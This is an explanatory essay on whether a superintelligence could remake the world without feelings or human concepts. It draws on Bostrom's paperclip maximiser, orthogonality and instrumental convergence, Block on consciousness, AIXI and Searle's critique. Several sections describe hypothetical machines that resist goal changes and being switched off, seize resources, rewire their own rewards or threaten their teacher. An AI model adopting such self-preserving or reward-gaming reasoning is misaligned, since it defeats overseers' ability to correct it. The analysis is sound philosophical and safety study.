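# Could a superintelligence remake the world without experience or an understanding of human concepts?

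## What the question asks and the terms it uses

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It has become the stock example in debates about whether a very capable artificial intelligence could destroy humanity by accident. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told the story in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). A well-meaning team of programmers builds a machine far more intelligent than any person, but makes a big mistake in designing its goals, so its top goal is to make paperclips. The machine is a better scientist, engineer and planner than its makers, and it resists every attempt to change its goal. It turns the earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

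Nobody in the story wishes anyone harm, and the machine can do what it does without hating people. The paperclips stand for any aim that people would find pointless. In a later paper, *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom added two more examples of such aims, counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi for ever.

### The claims inside the story

The question involves several claims, and a reader can accept some and reject others. The most basic is that a machine could be superintelligent. Another is that it could improve itself. Bostrom expected one superintelligence to lead to a more advanced one, partly through better hardware and partly through changes to its own source code. He thought the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years. A third claim is that the machine could remake the physical world.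 For this, Bostrom relied on mature molecular manufacturing, the precise construction of things from molecules up. He expected a superintelligence to develop it quickly, along with advanced weapons and self-reproducing space probes.

One of these abilities can exist without the others. A chess program can beat every human player without being able to rewrite itself or affect anything beyond the board. A program could revise its own code many times and stop improving at the level of a competent clerk. People have already changed much of the earth's surface without being superintelligent.

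The remaining claims are that the machine could perhaps do all this without feeling anything, and perhaps without sharing the concepts that people use. The original story includes neither claim. On experience, Bostrom wrote in 2003 only that the inner conscious life of an artificial intellect, "if it has one", may be quite different from ours. The machine in his story has not misunderstood anything, since it makes paperclips and that is its goal. People often confuse this story with another kind, in which the makers ask for something good, such as human happiness, and get a badly distorted version of it. Whether the machine grasps what people mean matters much only in that second kind of story.

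### Superintelligence, goals and optimisers

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people at almost everything, from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or a piece of cultured brain tissue, and he expressly left open whether it is conscious and has subjective experiences. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he is also noncommittal about "qualia", the philosophers' word for the felt qualities of experience, because his subject is the causes and consequences of superintelligence, not the metaphysics of mind. Müller and Cannon (2021) quote the passage in full in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*.

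The bar is high. Bostrom ruled out Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it was good at one narrow thing. He also ruled out companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are too loosely organised to count as a single intellect. (Nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community, as he pointed out.)

The definition is less neutral about human concepts than about consciousness, because it requires some knowledge of people. It includes social skills, so a system that could not persuade and negotiate at least as well as the most gifted people would not qualify. Bostrom even suggested that the makers of a superintelligence might ask it to work out the real intention behind their request.

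Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, similarly define it as the ability to predict and steer the world, whether or not the thing doing so works like a human brain. Their definition appears in *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

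The literature distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help achieve another goal. In Bostrom's example, most people file tax returns to avoid trouble, not because they value filing them. A paperclip maximiser would pursue steel, electricity and its own continued existence as instrumental goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.

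An optimiser is a process that selects actions or designs by how highly they score on some measure. A route planner that compares journeys by length is a simple example. The term is useful because it does not assume that the process wants anything. Bostrom suggests "optimization process" as a more neutral name for a cognitive system, which might be so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to a human belief or desire.

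### Two kinds of consciousness

"Feeling nothing" also needs some care, because "consciousness" covers more than feeling. The philosopher Ned Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, drew the distinction most later writers use, between phenomenal and access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, and a state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Block concedes that he cannot define this without circularity and that one can only point to examples such as seeing, smelling and being in pain. A state is access-conscious when its content is available for use in reasoning, in the rational control of action and in speech. Block does not require speech, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states.

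A runner with a bad knee can have both phenomenal and access consciousness of the injury. The feeling of pain is phenomenal. The information that something is wrong with the knee is access-conscious because the runner can use it to decide to stop, shift weight to the other leg and call a doctor.

Block argues that we can at least conceive of experience and access occurring separately. People with damage to the primary visual cortex sometimes have "blindsight": they say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet some can reliably guess whether a line there is vertical or horizontal when an experimenter makes them choose. Block imagines a patient with "superblindsight", who learns to prompt himself to guess, so that the knowledge that there is a horizontal line just comes to mind. He can reason from it and act on it, but he reports that it is nothing like seeing. A more extreme case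 is what philosophers call a zombie, a being that behaves like a conscious one but feels nothing. An example is a robot that performs the same computations as a person but whose silicon brain supports no experience. Conversely, someone deep in conversation may hear a pneumatic drill for some time before noticing it, which Block takes to be experience without full access.

He does not claim to know of any real case of access without experience, and he admits that the zombie robot is very controversial. Functionalists would reject it because they hold that having a mind, including experience, is a matter of having the right functional organisation, whatever the material. On their view, a robot organised exactly like a person would feel what the person feels.

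A superintelligence would almost certainly need access consciousness, or something with the same function, to reason and act on what it knows. It would presumably also need a good model of itself. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to be extremely good at examining and improving its own thinking, and they treat this self-awareness as separate from subjective experience. So the question of whether a superintelligence could feel nothing is only about phenomenal experience.

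### What it is to understand pain

"Understanding" is just as slippery, and the word "pain" brings out three things it can mean.

A system has predictive understanding of something if it has a model good enough to predict that thing and act on it. A hospital program that forecasts which patients will need more morphine on the night after surgery, and orders it in time, has some predictive understanding of pain.

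Felt understanding is knowing what an experience is like by having had it or one like it. For example, a doctor born unable to feel pain could become a leading expert on it. She may predict her patients' pain better than they can and still not know what pain feels like.

To share a concept is to apply a term to much the same cases as people do, including new and unusual ones. A person who shares the concept of pain counts a migraine, the ache in an amputated limb and the silent agony of a stoic as pain, but not an actor's scream or the damage alarm on a washing machine. A system that had learned to apply "pain" to whatever makes people shout would get many ordinary cases right, but it would miss the stoic's agony and wrongly include the excitement of a football crowd.

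The hospital program shows that a limited sort of prediction is possible without the shared concept. Complete prediction would be closer to having the concept, because a machine that could predict people's verdict on every possible case of pain could also sort the cases as they do, at least when asked.

Understanding pain does not settle whether the machine would care about it. A torturer may understand pain in all of these ways and use that understanding to cause more of it. Bostrom writes that an artificial mind need not care intrinsically about food, bodily injury or the protection of offspring, "not even to the slightest degree". A paperclip maximiser could know exactly what people mean by pain and give it no weight except where it affected paperclip production.

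### Four possible kinds of superintelligence

Experience may be present or absent, and so may human concepts, which gives four combinations.

| | Shares human concepts | Lacks human concepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Has experience** | An enlarged human mind | A sentient alien |
| **Has no experience** | A zombie expert on people | An unfeeling, alien optimiser |

The easiest kind of superintelligence to picture is an enlarged human mind. Bostrom's 2003 list of technologies includes uploading, which means scanning a particular brain and running the same structure on a computer so that it keeps the person's memory and personality. Suppose that an upload feels as the original person did, and that engineers then extend it until it outdoes everyone at everything. It would know what toothache is like and what counts as breaking a promise, but it could still be cruel or devoted to making paperclips.

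A superintelligence that understood human concepts but had no experience of its own would be something like Block's robot with superhuman abilities. It could write the best textbook on grief, judge borderline cases of torture as a thoughtful jury would, and talk a widower through a bad night.

A sentient alien would have feelings but would sort the world into different categories than people do. Bats may be a limited example, because many people think they have experiences but nobody thinks they have the concept of an insult or a contract. A superintelligence of this kind might suffer or take pleasure in making paperclips, and its feelings might have no human names.

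People who ask whether something could remake the world with neither experience nor human concepts worry most about the unfeeling, alien optimiser. It is also the hardest of the four machines to reconcile with Bostrom's definition, because it would have to outdo the best diplomats and salespeople without classifying human conduct as threats, favours or lies. Perhaps it could forecast people's behaviour as a weather model forecasts a storm, from quantities like pressure and temperature, with no category for a nice day. Whether such a good forecaster could lack the human categories is partly an empirical question, and present-day AI systems provide some evidence on it.

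Evidence about whether a system has experience does not settle whether it understands human concepts, and vice versa. If a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, sorts strange new cases of pain just as people do, that is evidence that it shares the concept, but not that it feels pain, because a zombie, which behaves like a person but has no experience, would sort them equally well. Similarly, showing that newborn babies feel pain would not show that they have the concept of pain, let alone the concept of a promise. Inferring one conclusion from the other requires a further premise, such as that nobody can have the concept of pain without having felt it, and that premise needs its own defence.

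Block wrote his paper to expose a similar mistake. Blindsight patients seem to have no experience of what is in their blind field, and they also cannot use information from it freely. Some researchers had concluded from this that the function of experience is to make information usable. But the patients also lack access consciousness of what is in the blind field, and that alone might explain why they cannot use the information freely.

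The two questions also differ in how easily they can be tested. Researchers can test whether a machine sorts cases as people do by giving it new cases, but there is no agreed test for experience. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *AI and Consciousness*, thinks that the most advanced AI systems might be as richly conscious as ordinary humans within five to thirty years, and that neither experts nor society at large will know whether they are.

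### Who stands where

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell all regard superintelligence as a serious danger, and none of them bases this on the machine feeling anything. Bostrom takes no position on whether it would have experiences. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence would not be conscious, but say their argument does not depend on this. Russell, in a passage that Müller and Cannon quote, describes AI research as building optimising machines that people feed objectives into.

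In a 2014 review, the philosopher John Searle rejected the whole account in Bostrom's book. He wrote that computers have literally no intelligence, motivation, autonomy or agency, and that a malicious motive cannot be real without consciousness. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard disagreed in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014), arguing that the danger lies in what the machine does, whether or not it is conscious.

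The philosopher David Pearce (2020), in *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, also gives experience a central place, but for a different reason. His "full-spectrum superintelligence" covers the subjective properties of mind as well as the formal ones. He calls this "Turing plus Shulgin", after the computing pioneer and a chemist famous for making and trying psychedelic drugs. Magnus Vinding, in *Consciousness: Orthogonal or Crucial?*, draws on Pearce to dispute Bostrom's neutrality. He argues that an entity that feels nothing cannot surpass the best humans in practically every field, because those fields include ethics and the science of mind.

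Other critics focus on whether the machine would understand what people mean. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Richard Loosemore says it is logically incoherent to imagine an AI that is programmed to be friendly but turns on the people it should serve. Hibbard is also one of these critics, although he sides against Searle. In an earlier dispute with Yudkowsky, he denied that a superintelligence would mistake tiny pictures of smiling faces for happy people.

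Müller and Cannon think that the case for danger depends on using "intelligence" in two senses. General intelligence, like a human being's, includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. Instrumental intelligence is only the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal, without questioning the goal itself. They accept that a badly designed or badly used instrumental system could still do very significant damage.

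In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, Francis Heylighen (2012) objects to the idea of a machine that becomes superintelligent in isolation, because he holds that intelligence depends on rich sensory and motor contact with the outside world. This is a version of what other writers call grounding, the connection of symbols to perception, action and the things they stand for. He expects superhuman intelligence to emerge only from a self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies, which he calls the "Global Brain". By Bostrom's definition, this network would be a superintelligence only if it were integrated enough to count as one intellect.

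## The case that capability needs neither experience nor human concepts

People who think a machine could remake the world without feeling anything argue that a very intelligent agent could pursue almost any goal, including goals no person would value. They also argue that a mechanism can predict and plan, and that one can describe the whole mechanism without mentioning feelings or human ideas. Bostrom defended the claim about goals in *The Superintelligent Will*, with support from an old view of motivation.

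### Any goal with any level of intelligence

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. A man who believes his train leaves at nine will hurry only if he also wants to catch it. If Hume was right, a paperclip maximiser could learn everything about human suffering and carry on as before, because it would have gained beliefs but no new desire. Hume's view therefore counters a natural objection to the orthogonality thesis, that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is worth doing and then do it.

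Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume being right, though. If some beliefs can motivate on their own, an agent might still have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might become extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs. Even if there are moral facts that would move anyone who fully understood them, a system might lack the faculty needed to understand them and still be excellent at planning.

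Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains unless they fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit considered this irrational, and Bostrom takes no side on that. The man might still be perfectly skilled at matching means to ends, for example by moving all his dental appointments to Tuesdays. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean this skill, and Müller and Cannon object that it is only instrumental intelligence.

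Bostrom's thesis has some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated set of values, and a machine that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be less intelligent would not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, not how easily engineers could give a superintelligence a particular goal. Bostrom separately suspects that a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would be easier to build than one with human values.

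The thesis also leaves open whether a machine has experiences, since one that suffers and one that feels nothing could both want paperclips. The thesis matters here because it removes one reason to think that great capability must bring human values with it.

### Why different goals could lead to the same behaviour

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some things would help an agent achieve almost any goal in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents can be expected to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, protecting one's final goals from change, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Even a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi might therefore be harmful, because it will produce more digits if it has more processors and more electricity, and if nobody switches it off.

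Resources matter most to the paperclip story. With good enough technology, an agent could turn almost any matter and energy, including the matter in human bodies, to almost any use. Acquiring more could also become very easy. Bostrom imagines a self-reproducing space probe that its owner would build and launch once, and that would then copy itself across much of the observable universe. Even a machine whose goals concerned only its home planet would have a reason to launch one, because it could use the resources the probes gathered to build defences for the planet and computers to work out how best to use it.

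Asking for a modest number of paperclips would not necessarily avoid the problem. Bostrom considers a machine whose goal is to make 32 of them. After making them, it could not be completely certain that there were 32 and that they all met the specification. It could count them again, then build better instruments and count again. Each check would add less confidence than the one before, but even a tiny gain would be reason to continue if the machine had no better use for its resources and using them had no downside. So it would keep acquiring resources in order to keep checking.

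The condition about cost is doing a lot of work there, and Bostrom attaches several others to the general thesis. An agent with poor technology might not find expansion worthwhile, and rivals might already hold everything within reach. An agent with good advisers might have little need to be clever itself. (The larva of the sea squirt swims about until it finds a rock to settle on, and then digests part of its own brain. Bostrom says that academics sometimes notice something similar in colleagues who get tenure.)

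Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks the usual argument gives too little reason to expect that agents will pursue whatever would be useful to them. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, power could be useful for many goals without many agents pursuing it, and many agents could pursue some power without permanently disempowering humanity. The argument for catastrophe requires that they go that far, and Thorstad argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence, including a well-known mathematical one, do not establish anything that strong.

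This is a good objection to the prediction that advanced AI systems in general will seize power. It has less force against a paperclip maximiser, which by definition has no other final goal to hold it back. Whether an agent seeks power also depends on its opportunities. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves that neither power nor any other convergent goal gives a complete ranking of the options an agent might face, so convergence often doesn't determine what an agent will do. But it argues that convergence is more likely to predict what agents do if they have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. The machine in Bostrom's story has such a chance, because it is far more capable than anyone who might oppose it.

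### Measuring intelligence by results

A machine with a strange goal might still need feelings or human concepts to pursue it well. Arguing otherwise requires an account of intelligence that doesn't assume either. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a definition that would apply to people, dogs and machines. They condensed psychologists' definitions into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

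To make this exact, they treat everything an agent does as an exchange of signals. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. It then sees the coins and gets a reward if it guessed correctly. With fair coins it should always guess one head, but if the coins were biased, a good agent would eventually learn this from the results and change its guess.

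An agent's universal intelligence is a weighted total of how well it does in all the environments that a computer could simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment and E is the set of all environments. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count the most. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

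Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure, because chess is only one environment, and a fairly complicated one. Legg and Hutter think a crude program would score higher by recording which actions have worked best after each observation and usually repeating them. If someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to Deep Blue in 1997, would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers adapted it.

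The score depends only on what the agent does. Legg and Hutter would therefore count a machine as highly intelligent even if it did well everywhere by looking up answers in an impossibly large table. They consider consciousness and understanding relevant only if these make a measurable difference to performance.

This is not an argument that intelligence can do without experience, because if experience helps agents succeed, conscious agents will score higher. Legg and Hutter describe a finding that would suggest it does help. If someone proved that no feasible machine could score above a certain limit, and humans scored above it, then humans would have to contain something that no computer can reproduce. They suggest that this might be consciousness.

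The weights are open to dispute. The length of a program depends on the basic computer it is written for, and Legg and Hutter admit that choosing a different one can change which of two agents scores higher. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses their attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments, but rejects their use of Occam's razor.

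### AIXI, the perfect agent on paper

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had devised some years earlier. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the definition into a single line, which is easier to follow when split in two:

$$w(x_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,x_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \Big( \sum_{t=k}^{m} r_t \Big)\, w(x_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m})$$

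The first line gives a weight, w, to each course that events might take. Each q is a program that might describe the world, and U is a general-purpose computer that runs it. The letter a stands for the agent's action on each turn, x for the observation and reward that come back, and the subscript 1:m for turns 1 to m. A program of length ℓ gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus ℓ, and w is the total weight of the programs that, given those actions, produce a particular sequence of observations and rewards. That sequence includes everything that has happened so far, so AIXI drops any program that predicted something that did not happen.

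The second line represents the agent's planning. The large brackets contain the sum of the rewards (r) from the present turn, k, to the agent's last turn, m. To their left, each sum averages over what the world might do next, and each "max" represents the agent's best response, turn by turn to the end. The "arg max" at the front selects the action with the highest expected total reward.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, AIXI has one turn left and a choice of two buttons, and only two programs fit everything it has seen. (In reality, infinitely many would.) The 10-bit program predicts a reward of 1 for the left button and 0 for the right. The 12-bit program predicts 0 for the left and 3 for the right. The first program is two bits shorter, so it has four times the weight, and AIXI in effect treats it as 80% likely. The expected reward is then 0.8 for the left button and 0.2 ×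 3 = 0.6 for the right, so AIXI presses the left one. An 8-bit program would have outweighed the other two combined, but AIXI has already dropped it because it predicted a reward yesterday that never came.

None of these steps involves a feeling. The closest thing to pleasure is r, a number that the agent adds up. The equation contains no human concepts either. Hutter does not supply AIXI with the idea of an object, a person or a promise, and he says that any categories it has are implicit in its programs. A robot with AIXI for a brain would start with almost no knowledge of the world. It would have to learn to see and speak from scratch, and without a teacher it would soon run out of battery. Hutter leaves it to philosophers to decide whether it would be conscious.

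But AIXI might well acquire human concepts. Suppose it has to predict what a widow will say at her husband's funeral. A program that predicts her well may contain something that functions as a concept of grief, because a program without it would have to be longer or less accurate. So AIXI shows that nobody has to put human concepts in at the start, but not that an agent could become excellent at predicting people without acquiring any.

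Yudkowsky and Soares raise a similar complication about experience in a note to *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, another page of their online supplement. Some of AIXI's candidate programs simulate whole universes. If consciousness does not depend on what a mind is made of, some of those universes contain conscious observers, so in a sense AIXI contains them too. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the observers are not steering AIXI. That seems right, but the observers still make AIXI an odd example of a system without experience.

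### How much AIXI proves

Nobody can build AIXI. Hutter calls it a theory or definition rather than an algorithm, because a computer could at best get closer and closer to its answers. Researchers have built rough approximations, and by 2012 one of these programs had learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. That was an achievement for a single general program, but it is far short of the ability needed to remake the world.

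AIXI is also separate from its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, mention a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who affects the game by pressing buttons but can't be changed by anything in it. AIXI likewise assumes that nothing in its environment can overwrite how it chooses actions. This makes it a seriously incomplete model of the paperclip maximiser, which has to foresee what would happen if people switched it off or if it rewrote its own code.

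An obvious fix is to have the agent predict its own actions along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this can fail even in a world that only repeats the agent's last action back to it. A person would spot the pattern at once, but for some sequences of actions the agent never reliably learns it. They do not know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence itself. They think a more sophisticated version solves this problem, but that version still assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how the agent would handle improvements to itself.

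*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) has since set out a theory of agents that treat themselves as part of the universe they predict. Such an agent can reason that another agent built like itself will probably make the same choice, and may cooperate for that reason. These agents are idealisations too.

AIXI also differs from the story in that it maximises a reward signal, not paperclips. If engineers rewarded it for each paperclip, it would make paperclips only to get the reward. Legg and Hutter admit that a perfect agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum for ever. Hutter thinks AIXI probably would not take "drugs" in this way, because it would die and lose its later rewards, but he lists threatening its teacher as another way it might get more reward.

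Despite these limits, AIXI shows that there is no contradiction in the idea of an agent that is as capable as possible, on a reasonable definition of capability, and that follows a procedure with no step for feeling anything. Someone who thinks that good planning inherently requires experience has to explain what is missing from the equation.

But a system with unlimited computing power would need almost nothing else. It could play perfect chess by working through every possible game, without using ideas such as an exposed king. People need those ideas because they can look only a few moves ahead. Although Deep Blue could search far more positions than any person, its programmers still built human ideas about good and bad positions into its scoring.

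Yudkowsky and Soares give an even more extreme example, a time machine that produces random actions and resets history until it gets a particular outcome. It would be extraordinarily good at steering the future without thinking, but no one would infer that a real general doesn't need to think. Similarly, we cannot infer from AIXI which shortcuts a finite machine would need, or whether experience and human concepts are among them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept at least part of this, saying that if superhuman planning in the real world does require consciousness, the reason must lie in some subtler aspect of cognition that AIXI does not capture.

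### The expected paperclip maximiser

In an exchange with Pearce, Yudkowsky described a machine that is closer to the one in Bostrom's story. It learns a model of the world from its senses, then searches through possible plans, using the model to predict how many paperclips each would lead to. Its motors carry out the plan with the highest number. The design includes no pleasure or pain. Yudkowsky challenges doubters by arguing that any superintelligence could presumably work out how many paperclips each action leads to, and that an engineer could then connect the answer to a motor.

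The machine does need some test for what counts as a paperclip, so it needs at least a rough substitute for one human concept. But a bad substitute could leave it just as dangerous. If the test accepted any bent piece of wire of the right size, the machine would fill the world with things nobody would call paperclips.

Suppose the machine runs a small factory and is comparing three plans for the next ten years. It could leave the factory as it is and make 1 million paperclips. It could borrow money to build a second factory, with an 80% chance of making 3 million paperclips and a 20% chance of failing and making only 500,000. The expected number is 0.8 × 3,000,000 + 0.2 × 500,000, or 2.5 million. Or it could change its own goal to making people happier, in which case it would soon close the factory and spend its money on hospitals.

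| Plan | Expected paperclips | Expected people made happier |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the factory as it is | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Build a second factory | 2,500,000 | 0 |
| Rewrite the goal | 200,000 | 4,000,000 |

The machine builds the second factory because it scores outcomes by its current goal, which counts only paperclips. It would do so even if it correctly predicted that, after the rewrite, its later self would do a great deal of good, approve of the change and refuse to change back. So the machine in Bostrom's story can resist attempts to change its goal without feeling any attachment to paperclips.

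In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, also from their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a similar story about a machine that wants only tiny titanium cubes. It can see that it would be happy if it changed itself to pursue happiness, but it declines because there would be fewer cubes. They compare it to a person offered a pill that would make her obsessed with titanium cubes. After taking it she would beg not to go back, but that is no reason for her to take it now.

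This reasoning does not hold for every design. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved that it holds if the agent predicts how changing itself would affect its later behaviour and judges the future by its current utility function, the rule that gives each outcome a score. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had similarly concluded that an agent would not choose to modify its utility function.

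If the factory machine judged each plan by the goal it would have afterwards, it would compare 2.5 million paperclips with 4 million happier people, pick the larger number and rewrite its goal. It would score even higher with a goal that gave the maximum score whatever happened. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that does this. It finds a bug in its text interface and submits a command that permanently sets its utility to 1. After that, it has no reason to play chess and only needs to stop anyone from reversing the change.

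A machine might also fail to predict the effects of changing itself. It would then expect to keep making paperclips after the rewrite, and so might not reject the change.

Even a well-designed agent will sometimes change its goal. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that loses good deals because nobody trusts it to keep its word. Suppose a customer would order 5 million paperclips from the factory, but only if the machine verifiably came to value keeping agreements for its own sake. The machine would adopt the new value because doing so would score 5 million on its current goal. An agent may also change its goal because it wants to become a certain kind of agent, such as a compassionate one, or drop part of its goal because storing that part takes more resources than it is worth.

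Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first superintelligence to be messier than this, with many strange preferences only loosely related to what its makers trained it to do. The simple machine is useful as a second example of a mind, because people who know only human minds can easily assume that every mind must work the same way.

### Are feelings one solution among many?

Feelings are useful to people. Curiosity, for example, leads them to investigate things that turn out to matter. Yudkowsky and Soares do not deny this, but they think other methods could achieve the same results. A machine could estimate how much better its decisions would be if it knew the answer to a question, a quantity that decision theorists call the value of information. It could learn from past results that strange noises in the bathroom are always worth checking and that discoloured patches of ground are worth checking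 only when doing so takes little effort. When a plan went badly, it could change its predictions without feeling disappointed. Stockfish, a chess program, plays better than any human without needing the prospect of a thrilling victory.

*Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare* gives three comparisons, the simplest of which is with robot arms. Human arms need blood to work, but robot arms can lift things without it.

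Yudkowsky and Soares also compare thinking to sneezing. One could in principle build something like a human body without a brain and make it sneeze by sending its muscles the right nerve signals, but there would be no feeling of sneezing. They infer that the parts that produce a sneeze are different from the parts that produce the feeling, and they expect the same to be true of thoughts. If so, one could build a variant of the brain that solved the same practical problems but felt none of its thinking, though they allow that it might need extra parts to do whatever the feelings do in us.

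The third comparison is with analogous structures, which do the same job in different animals but have different origins. Fireflies make light with their own chemicals, while deep-sea anglerfish keep glowing bacteria in a small organ. Mammals grind food with teeth, and birds grind it with swallowed stones in a gizzard. Bats make their echolocation calls in the larynx, and dolphins make theirs in the nose.

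This argument could appear to assume its conclusion. The comparison with robot arms works because we know what arms are for and that blood supplies their muscles with oxygen, which an electric motor does not need. But nobody has established what experience does in a human mind. A machine can do without it if it is like blood, but not if it is more like grip, which a robot arm must have in some form to pick anything up. The animal examples do not settle the question. Fireflies and anglerfish make light with different chemistry, but both need a source of energy. Some features of a solution are optional and others are necessary, and examples of optional ones do not show which kind experience is.

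The sneeze is a better example, because a sneeze could plausibly happen without the feeling that accompanies it. But sneezing is a reflex, so to extend the point to thinking, Yudkowsky and Soares need evidence that a thought and the feeling of having it come from different mechanisms. They cite pocket calculators and chess programs, which do arithmetic and play chess without the conscious experience of a human mathematician or grandmaster.

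The comparisons are a fair reply, though, to the common argument that machines must need feelings because people use them, since different things often do the same job in different ways. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly use the comparisons this way, and conclude only that they see "no particular reason to strongly expect" experience in a superintelligence.

Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras (2022), in *On the independence between phenomenal consciousness and computational intelligence*, make a stronger claim, that experience and the ability to solve computational problems are independent. They also use chess programs as an example, and hold that ordinary software is almost certainly not conscious. Functionalists might accept this for a chess program but not for all software, because they would expect a program with the right organisation to feel something. Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras also mention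 conscious people who would do badly on tests of problem-solving. These cases show that experience does not guarantee high performance, but the question for superintelligence is whether high performance can exist without experience.

Deep Blue is good evidence that world-class chess does not require experience, because few people think it felt anything. But chess has fixed rules, a fully visible board and a clear winner. A superintelligence would also have to choose which problems to work on, examine its own reasoning and deal with people trying to deceive it. Yudkowsky and Soares add slime moulds, stock markets and evolution to their examples of problem-solving without apparent experience, but none of these does all three either. They accept that experience may be part of how people reflect on their own thinking, but doubt that it is the only way to do so.

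Yudkowsky and Soares also stress that an AI could become conscious even if it doesn't need to be. AI companies train their systems to predict what humans will say, and a system that does this well may copy some of the machinery that makes humans conscious. It might model people in such detail that the models were briefly conscious, or it might use that machinery for other tasks and end up with feelings of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a superintelligence would later find more efficient ways to do the same work and discard whatever consciousness it had. That is a guess, and it depends on whether there is a more efficient way to do whatever experience does.

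## Searle's case that an unconscious machine has no motives

John Searle agreed that machines can do a great deal without feeling anything, but he saw this as a reason not to fear them. In "What Your Computer Can't Know", his review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he argued that a computer without consciousness has no motives and so cannot set out to destroy anyone. The review appeared in The New York Review of Books in October 2014.

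### The argument of the review

Searle began with the history of the word "computer", which once meant a person, usually a woman, who did calculations. He thought that people compute in a literal sense and that machines do not. Two critical replies quote his reasoning at length. One is MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The other is a blog post, *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite* (2017). The argument goes roughly like this:

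1. Some features of the world are observer-independent. Mountains and molecules exist whatever anyone thinks. Other features are observer-relative. A piece of paper is money only because people treat it as money.
2. When a person consciously adds 2 and 2, the computation is observer-independent. In a pocket calculator, only the changes in electrical state are observer-independent. They count as addition because people interpret them that way.
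3. So nothing psychological is going on in the calculator, and the same is true of any other computer, however powerful.
4. Intelligence, motivation, autonomy and agency are psychological, so a computer literally has none of them.
5. A superintelligent computer could destroy us out of malice only if its malice were real, and without consciousness it could not be.
6. Therefore, there is no real danger of superintelligent computers rising up and killing us all by themselves.

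Searle allowed that a nonliving thing could have a mind. He regarded the brain as a biological mechanism and compared it to the heart. An artificial heart pumps blood although it contains no muscle, whereas a computer model of a heart pumps nothing. An artificial brain would similarly have to produce consciousness, not just simulate it. Searle did not know how much of the brain's chemistry this would require. Biological theories of consciousness take more definite positions on that question.

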